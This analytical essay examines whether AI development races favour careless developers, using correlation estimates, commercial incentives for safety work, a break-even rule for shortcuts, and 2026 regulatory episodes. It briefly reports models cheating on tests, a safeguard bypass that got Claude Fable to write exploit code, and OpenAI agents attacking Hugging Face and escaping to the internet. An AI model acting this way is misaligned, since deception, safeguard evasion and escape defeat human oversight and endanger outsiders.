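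The selection claim is mostly about harm to outsiders, because a catastrophe would hurt many people who had no part in the race. DORA's surveys and the textile experiment measure faults that hurt the organisations that make them. Their results should therefore be discounted considerably as evidence about r.

### A range for the correlation

The size of that discount can be illustrated with invented inputs. Suppose carelessness about the product has a correlation of −0.5 with engineering skill, and a correlation of 0.4 with carelessness about outsiders. If skill is related to care for outsiders only through care for the product, the correlation between skill and carelessness about outsiders is

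−0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2.

The discount goes further because A, the ability term in the selection condition, includes chips, money and data as well as skill. If skill and resources vary equally and independently, and resources have nothing to do with care, then

r = −0.2 / √2 ≈ −0.14.

With a six-month spread in ability, that would almost cancel a one-month advantage from carelessness, since the break-even value is −1/6. If the two kinds of carelessness were correlated at 0.8 instead of 0.4, r would be about −0.28. But if companies with more resources were also slightly less careful, with a correlation of 0.2, r would be zero in the original example.

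Whether richer companies appear less careful depends on which companies are compared. Among the five American developers that FutureSearch ranked by computing power, those with more computing power tended to have worse safety grades (rank correlation −0.7). Adding Mistral and the three Chinese companies changes the correlation to about +0.5, assuming all four have fewer chips than the Americans. Neither figure is reliable with so few companies, and FutureSearch's list is out of date.

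The September capability scores suggest a more negative r, about −0.8 if carelessness saves a month. That estimate deserves some weight because it is based on the companies actually in the race, but it relies on imperfect safety grades for only nine of them.

A reasonable range for r is −0.5 to +0.1, with a best guess of about −0.2. These figures are judgements, not statistical estimates. The table shows what this range would mean for a race between five developers. Each percentage is the chance that the winner is less careful than average.

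| r | Carelessness saves 1 month, ability spread 6 months | Carelessness saves 1 month, ability spread 3 months | Carelessness saves 3 months, ability spread 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| −0.2 | 48% | 56% | 64% |
| 0 | 58% | 65% | 71% |
| +0.1 | 62% | 69% | 74% |

At the best guess for r, differences in competence roughly cancel a one-month saving if the spread in ability is six months, but not if it is three months, which is closer to the spread in the September scores without Mistral. They don't cancel a three-month saving at either spread. The more evenly matched the developers are, the stronger the link between carelessness and poor engineering must be to cancel a given saving. With a three-month spread, a one-month saving becomes a disadvantage only if r is below −1/3.

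## When safety and reliability work helped a developer commercially

Safety work can also make a developer faster by earning it money to spend on chips and researchers. A safer model may be easier to use, and business customers may trust its developer more. Good researchers may prefer to work for that developer, and its engineers may have fewer failures to fix.

The extra income has to be large to change the race. In Gan's growth model, where a developer's computing power doubles every six months, having a fraction g more of it throughout puts the developer ahead by at most

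6 × log₂(1 + g) months.

A company that earned enough to buy 10% more computing power would gain at most 25 days. It would need at least 17% more computing power to make up for a six-week delay.

### Training from human feedback

The clearest example is training from human feedback, which began partly as safety research. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.

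Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, and they used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion parameters.

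OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Training on human feedback probably made it good enough to keep people's interest, but its sudden popularity may owe more to the chat window and the price. Models trained this way had been the default on OpenAI's paid programming interface since January 2022 without attracting a mass audience. ChatGPT was free, anyone could use it in a browser, and it ran on a newer model than GPT-3.

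Careless companies have the same commercial reason as careful ones to train their chatbots on human comparisons of answers. The method also corrects only the faults that raters notice. It makes a model more polite and obedient, but it can miss deception, and it does nothing to protect the model from theft.

### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic's growth among businesses is the main recent example. Its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That was $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), and 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year.

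Sources disagree on whether Anthropic leads OpenAI. VentureBeat reports December 2025 figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture capital firm, surveyed large companies and found OpenAI well ahead. The Decoder notes that this survey covered 100 executives and that a16z has invested in OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) gives a third set of figures, from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses.

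| Measure | Reported by | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on language models, December 2025 | VentureBeat | 40% | 27% |
| Share of the coding market, December 2025 | VentureBeat | 54% | 21% |
| Large companies using its models in production | a16z | 44% | 78% |
| Share of large companies' model spending, as they expected it for 2026 | The Decoder | 18% | 53% |
| Ramp's business customers using it, April 2026 | Axios | 34.4% | 32.3% |

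Each investor's survey favours the company it has invested in. Ramp's payment data is probably more trustworthy, although Ramp's customers may not be typical. Anthropic was still ahead in that data in August, but OpenAI was gaining, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026).

These figures don't show why companies chose one supplier over the other. VentureBeat argues that Claude won customers by being more predictable than its competitors, rather than smarter, but the Klick Health executive it cites as an example was praising the quality of Claude's writing in business documents. Coding ability is a better explanation. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic led OpenAI by 33 percentage points in coding but only 13 overall. Reliability work, such as stopping models from cheating on tests, may have contributed to that ability.

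The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of whether businesses mainly wanted a careful supplier. If they did, better models from competitors should not have hurt Anthropic much. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17 billion but growth slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the rise at 45% over three months, using a slightly lower preliminary figure. That pace would multiply revenue about 4.4 times in a year, compared with Todd's earlier estimate of ten times.

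Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors', and also mentions problems with how Fable retains data. Anthropic lost momentum even though it had the best safety grade of any developer that summer. Begeek likewise reports that companies switch easily between models based on performance, price and data restrictions.

Trust matters to some buyers. In a16z's survey, 65% of executives preferred established suppliers when they had the choice. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* lists their reasons as trust, integration with existing systems and simple purchasing. The executives may therefore have been thinking more of a familiar software company than of how an AI developer handles catastrophic risks.

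Anthropic's growth also owes a lot to the size of the market. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on deploying AI, more than four times as much as the year before. But the market may be slowing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October, a month in which Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose 14%. Anthropic must have been taking business from competitors or growing mainly among customers outside Ramp's data.

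Revenue from customers pays for computing power, whatever attracted them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The evidence from buyers doesn't support the claim that as much as a fifth of Anthropic's revenue depends on its reputation for care. If it did, that revenue could pay for a six-week delay.

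### Recruitment and the "Race to the Top"

Amodei thinks responsible conduct benefits a developer mainly by attracting staff. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of whom had joined because of some specific responsible practice, "X". Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

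Amodei has seen this recruitment first-hand, but he has an interest in describing it favourably, and his essay doesn't say what the practices were or how many recruits cited each one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests another reason why recruits might mention a practice. Candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture to be hired, so they may praise the practice to show that they do, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

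It is hard to tell why a practice spreads. For example, Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and a White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. A competitor that now adopts the practice might be trying to attract recruits, responding to the government, or both.

If Amodei is right, a careful company gains staff at first, but the gain shrinks as others copy it. As developers become more alike in their level of care, competition favors careless ones less, but the careful company doesn't become any faster. Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

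Safety practices help a company recruit only if candidates know about them. A company can attract people by publishing safety reports or admitting outside evaluators, but it gains much less from checking its internal models thoroughly if nobody outside hears of it. Competitors will more readily copy practices that take little time or money than those that take a lot, such as a long wait before training.

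### What caution has cost Anthropic

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei answered by listing nine decisions from the past year that had improved safety at a commercial cost.

The delay to Mythos affected the race most directly. Constantin quotes Amodei as writing that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But the delay did not visibly hurt sales. Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's data in April, while only selected partners could use Mythos, and its growth slowed after Fable went on sale. It might still have grown faster if it had sold Mythos to everyone in February. Holding back the first Claude model in 2022 may have hurt Anthropic more, because ChatGPT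 became the first widely used chatbot.

Strict safeguards can drive customers away. Amodei said that biologists joke about Anthropic's biological safeguards and that competitors sometimes use the safeguards as a selling point against the company. Fable's added classifier sent most of Saxton's debugging tasks to another model, so customers who paid for the strongest model often did not get it. Better classifiers stop fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic's later ones did, so part of this loss should be temporary, but a company with no filters would avoid even that part.

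Anthropic also lost government business. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War declared it a supply-chain risk. Courts have since disagreed about the designation. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

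The company's total revenue kept growing after February, so it could afford the loss. The refusal restricted only what customers could do with its models and did not slow training, so it affected the race only through lost income. The same is true of Anthropic's decision not to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin's criticisms include cases where the company chose the less cautious course, such as its dropped promise to pause and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei defended the change to the promise as necessary flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and two other matters better.

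Anthropic's stock-market listing, planned for November, could make such sacrifices harder. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. He says the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had distrusted Musk.

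Anthropic has more freedom than Twitter had. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders will therefore find it hard to force Anthropic to drop a costly precaution. But experts told Ortutay that the company also has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, so these rules do little to require caution.

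### Why businesses pay for a safer model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains how a developer can profit from safety even if accidents never harm it directly. In the paper's example, several travel agencies use the same AI model to answer customers' questions. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agencies will pay the developer more for a safer model.

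The provider first decides how much safety data to train on, n. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety data of its own, k, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent β measures how quickly extra data prevents them, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data suits an agency's particular work.

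Each agency adds data until a further example would cost more than it saves. The total it aims for is

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of an example. If the provider has already supplied that much protection, the agency adds nothing.

Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety training, because a safer agency has lower costs and can take sales from the others. If there are five agencies with very similar products (a substitutability of 0.8, where 1 means identical), and β and ρ are both 0.5, each agency aims for about 2.4 times as much safety training as would maximise the whole industry's profit.

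The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for all of its own safety training but shares the gains with the agencies. If each agency pays a fixed subscription, has the same bargaining power as the provider, and still adds data of its own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference, so the chatbots are no less safe, but each agency pays separately for training that the provider could have done once for all of them.

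When the provider has enough customers, it does all the safety training itself, and any shortfall then reaches the public. In the same example, the provider would collect about two-thirds as much data as would be best for the industry and its consumers together. Even that benchmark is too low, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

The model explains well why companies pay to prevent everyday errors, but Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes the AI less useful, although some real methods do lower performance. The model also has only one provider, so it can't show whether safety helps one developer overtake another.

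### Harms to customers and harms to everyone else

The incentive in Tsoy's model depends on the customer bearing some of the harm. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot misleads people or leaks their data, but it is unlikely to lose anything when a stranger uses the same AI model to design a biological weapon. A filter against such weapons therefore has almost no value to the agency, and is worse than no filter if it sometimes blocks harmless questions.

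A developer's own potential losses don't fill this gap, because they are limited to what the company is worth. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $50 trillion of damage could pay for at most 2% of it. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because the filing is meant to inform investors, but it also reflects whose losses affect a company's share price.

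The table sorts the main kinds of safety work by who would suffer if a developer skipped them. The last column is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Safety work | Who bears most of the harm | How the work can earn money | How much of it a profit-seeking developer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Customers | More usable product | Nearly all |
| Preventing errors and cheating on tasks | Customers | Reliability, fewer repairs | Most |
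| Protecting customers' data | Customers | Trust | Most |
| Protecting model weights from theft | The developer and outsiders | Keeps competitors from copying the model | Some |
| Monitoring models used internally | The developer and outsiders | Fewer incidents and interruptions | Some |
| Filters against biological weapons | Outsiders | Reputation, recruitment | Little |
| Waiting until a model is safe to train or use | Outsiders | Reputation, recruitment | Very little |

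The first three kinds of work can make a developer richer and therefore faster, but they give careful companies little advantage over careless ones that want to make money. A careless developer saves the most, relative to what it gives up, by skipping the last two. The best commercial reason to do that work anyway is recruitment, since employees may care about harm to outsiders even when customers do not.

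Self-interest gives a developer reason to do some of the work of securing model weights and monitoring internal activity, but not all the work that safety requires. A company would pay to keep a competitor from stealing its model, since the theft would cost it sales. It has less reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service that would never sell the model, even if theft by that service would be far more dangerous.

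## Whether incidents, regulators and courts take the advantage back

A developer that skips a biological-weapons filter or a long wait loses few customers. But skipping safety work can lead to an accident, and a backlash from regulators, courts or the developer's own staff could then delay it by as much time as it saved.

### The break-even rule

A shortcut that saves d weeks pays, on average, only if

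d > p × L,

where p is the chance that a resulting incident comes before the finish and L is the number of weeks the incident then costs. Suppose a shortcut saves three weeks and an incident costs eight. If p is 0.5, the developer saves three weeks and loses four on average, so it ends up a week behind. If p is 0.2, it loses only 1.6 weeks on average and comes out 1.4 weeks ahead.

Only incidents that the shortcut causes should count towards p. If a careful developer has a 30% chance of the same eight-week penalty and a careless one has a 50% chance, p is the difference, 0.2, and the shortcut still saves time on average.

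The penalty matters less as the finish approaches, because a hidden fault has less time to cause an incident. The table assumes that the fault is equally likely to cause one in any week, with a 50% chance over a full year.

| Weeks left before the finish | Chance of an incident before the finish | Average effect of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50% | 1.0 week lost |
| 35 | 37% | None |
| 26 | 29% | 0.7 weeks gained |
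| 13 | 16% | 1.7 weeks gained |
| 4 | 5% | 2.6 weeks gained |

A developer that followed these figures would be careful until about eight months before the finish and careless afterwards, just when its models were becoming dangerous. Regulators and courts also take time to react. If a penalty came three months after the incident, it would not deter a developer with 13 weeks left.

The rule compares averages, but the first developer to finish wins the race. A developer that is two weeks behind will lose if it does nothing. A shortcut that saves three weeks but has a 50% chance of an eight-week penalty slows it by a week on average, yet gives it an even chance of finishing first. When several developers take the shortcut, it is also more likely that at least one avoids the penalty. If three of five equally able developers take it, one of the three wins 87.5% of the time. Luck matters less when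 abilities differ. With a three-month spread in ability, one of the three wins about 58% of the time, slightly below the 60% expected if the shortcut made no difference.

A penalty that falls on every developer doesn't change their order. If an incident costs the offender L weeks and costs its rivals L′ weeks, the shortcut improves the offender's position whenever

d > p × (L − L′).

In the example with p at 0.5, the offender's one-week loss would become a one-week gain if the regulator stopped the offender for eight weeks and everyone else for four. If the regulator stopped everyone for eight weeks, the offender would keep its whole three-week advantage.

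### Robotaxis, airliners and nuclear reactors

In the robotaxi industry, one accident removed a leading competitor. In August 2023, California allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

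Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo was providing 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025.

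Cruise's fines came to only about $2.1 million, so nearly all the harm came from losing its permits and General Motors' confidence. California penalized mainly Cruise, delaying Waymo's next expansion by a few weeks in early 2024 before approving it. But Cruise suffered partly for how it dealt with officials after the crash, and General Motors also blamed the cost of the business and growing competition. The case is therefore imperfect evidence that regulators punish careless engineering.

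Boeing's penalty was also large, but it came much later. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and promised airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

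Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, and the US did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it as compensation to airlines. Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018, six more than Airbus, but only 380 in 2019, when Airbus delivered 863.

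Boeing lost far more time than it could have saved by limiting pilot training. But airlines had been flying the MAX for 22 months before the grounding. If the race had ended within a year of the first delivery, Boeing would have kept its whole advantage.

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by restricting the whole US nuclear industry. It stopped licensing new reactors and did not issue another full-power operating licence until August 1980. It also imposed new safety requirements on every US plant, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

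The plant's owner suffered most, because its undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985 and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. But the owner's customers, insurers, other utilities and the government helped pay for the clean-up, and careful utilities had to wait for their licences along with careless ones. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the following years, although high costs and slow growth in demand had already ended most new orders. France kept building reactors quickly. A US penalty on every American AI developer might likewise leave their order unchanged while helping foreign competitors.

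### Grok

AI regulators have so far acted mainly on products. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and a Turkish court blocked some of its content. xAI released Grok 4 the next day. Within a week, the US Department of Defense announced contracts of up to $200 million each with xAI and three competitors.

The reaction was stronger in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened a formal investigation, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing such images. X, the social network that hosts Grok, limited the image tool.

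Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% under the EU's law on online platforms. (The Commission's €120 million fine on X in December 2025 was for other matters, such as misleading verification badges.) But both investigations concern what Grok shows to the public, so xAI could comply by changing a filter and continue training as before.

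xAI's later progress gives no sign of a serious delay. The company raised $20 billion in January 2026, while the scandal was going on, and Grok 4.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July. xAI might have done even better without the investigations, but any time it lost to them was too little to keep it from approaching the frontier.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family but denied responsibility for the death.

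If the allegation about testing is true, the shortcut saved OpenAI weeks or months in May 2024. The first of these lawsuits was filed 15 months later, after the company had released GPT-5. OpenAI responded to the concerns about teenagers with parental controls and other changes to ChatGPT, none of which required it to stop training new models.

Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, changed its business more. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and in November the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families for undisclosed sums. Character.AI lost a group of users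 through the restriction, but it was no longer trying to compete at the frontier, so its experience is weak evidence about the race there.

The largest settlement of this period concerned copyright. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries, about four years after it began doing so in 2021. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The settlement was nearly a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, but the company had just raised $13 billion, and by October 2026 it was earning $1.5 billion a week.

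### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

Two laws deal more directly with frontier developers. The EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet transparency and safety obligations since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

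Three per cent of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue. By Gan's formula, losing 3% of its computing power for the whole takeoff period would delay a developer by at most about eight days, and a single fine should delay it by less. Removal from the European market would hurt the developer more, although it could still train its next model elsewhere.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every six and a half minutes at its October revenue rate.

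The law's first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this. xAI may also have violated the law when it released Grok 4.5 without a safety report, if it failed to publish the information the law requires. But a $1 million penalty would be much too small to make a company give up even one day of its lead.

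Neither law requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. A state that could withhold such permission would have the kind of power California used against Cruise.

### Government holds on models in 2026

The US government delayed or restricted access to frontier models several times in 2026. The most severe case was its order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic launched them. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners to defend computer systems.

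On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it shut both models off for all customers.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

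Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but other details also suggest that the order did not result from unusual carelessness. The company had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests. It says government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. A less careful developer could have released a similar model with weaker safeguards that people could get around without a clever method.

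The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic shut it off. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to tell the government about malicious use, watch for security risks and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised government partners earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and significant computing power. The classifier Anthropic added to Fable blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time.

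In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied, although it was not under an order, and began a limited preview on 26 June.

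OpenAI told customers that such a process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

It is disputed how voluntary this was. According to Fortune (2026), an executive order of 2 June had asked agencies to set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order also bars mandatory licensing, so a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had needed no permission and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Anthropic had lost access to its best models two weeks earlier under export-control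 powers, so OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously.

The White House also intervened twice in who could use new models. In July, it was dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In September, it asked both developers to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The request may have made the developers less careful, since it delayed a check by outside experts without necessarily delaying the models.

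| Date in 2026 | Models | What the government did | Developer affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordered a ban on foreign users, which led to a full shutdown | Anthropic |
| 26 June to 9 July | GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | OpenAI |
| July | New frontier models | Decided which companies could have access | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| September | New frontier models | Asked for a delay in British testing | Anthropic and OpenAI |

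(The order on Fable formally ended on 30 June. Some of Mythos's US users regained access after government approval on 26 June, and other partners had to wait longer.)

These interventions fell on the two companies with the best safety grades that summer. The government was reacting to what their models could do, especially in hacking, and the most capable developers were also the most careful. Such a penalty adds little or nothing to p in the break-even rule, because even a careful developer can face it. It may even help careless followers, whose weaker models attract less attention.

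The two holds in 2026 changed the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI by only six days, because Anthropic lost 19 days of public access and OpenAI lost 13. Neither hold stopped training. Anthropic kept selling its older models and made an operating profit in the quarter that included most of those 19 days.

The order could have slowed Anthropic's research a little, because it also barred the company's own foreign staff from using the two models. But even if every researcher had lost all AI help for 19 days, METR's estimates imply the company would have lost only about a week of progress. The order actually covered only some of its staff, and those staff could still use other Claude models.

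### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is meant to be "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

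The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, as Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps a stricter law, but no fixed loss of time or money. L is therefore close to zero unless the government adds penalties.

The accord could still weaken the selection claim by making developers' safety practices more alike. Its signatories include xAI and Meta, which had the lowest safety grades of the large American developers. If audits led them to do more of the safety work that Anthropic and OpenAI already do, they would save less time by cutting corners. But audits without penalties will probably have less effect on companies that don't care about the findings.

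Gan's model also suggests that better safety work alone would leave much of the danger in place. In its main scenario, requiring every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A slower pace chosen for the developers' joint benefit lowers it to about 4%. These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but they illustrate why an agreement about audits may do much less than one about speed.

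### Small fines and uninterrupted training

Fines have been small beside developers' revenue, which is one objection to relying on penalties. Even the largest fine for a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act would be worth a few days of progress, and the largest under SB 53 would be worth minutes of income. Other penalties can be larger. Cruise paid only about $2.1 million in fines but lost its business, and the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market within hours. A government that wanted to impose a large L could do so without passing a law on fines.

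A stronger objection is that penalties fall on released products more than on training. The Grok investigations, the families' lawsuits against OpenAI and the officials' decision to hold back GPT-5.6 all concerned products that the public could use or soon would. A company racing to train a dangerous model first could accept every restriction imposed in these cases and lose very little time. It could also avoid most of them by keeping its best models for internal use.

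The incidents of 2026 interrupted training mainly because the developers chose to stop. OpenAI lost far more training time to its own pauses, which followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a later escape to the internet, than to any regulator. Pressure from staff may have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quotes Dan Shipper, head of the software company Every, who described "a lot of real concern" among researchers. A developer whose managers and staff cared less would have faced a smaller L from the same incident, so the penalty is weakest for the companies that most need deterring.

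A worse accident could change this by leading governments to halt training themselves. That threat already seems to influence companies. Within nine hours on 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that this may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause.

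But such a crackdown would probably apply to every American developer, as the licensing pause did after Three Mile Island. It could make the race safer by slowing it down, yet a developer that had gained three weeks by cutting corners would still be three weeks ahead when training resumed. To remove that advantage, a government would have to stop the careless developer for longer than its rivals. It would also have to discover the shortcut before the race ended, which is difficult when the only evidence is inside the company.
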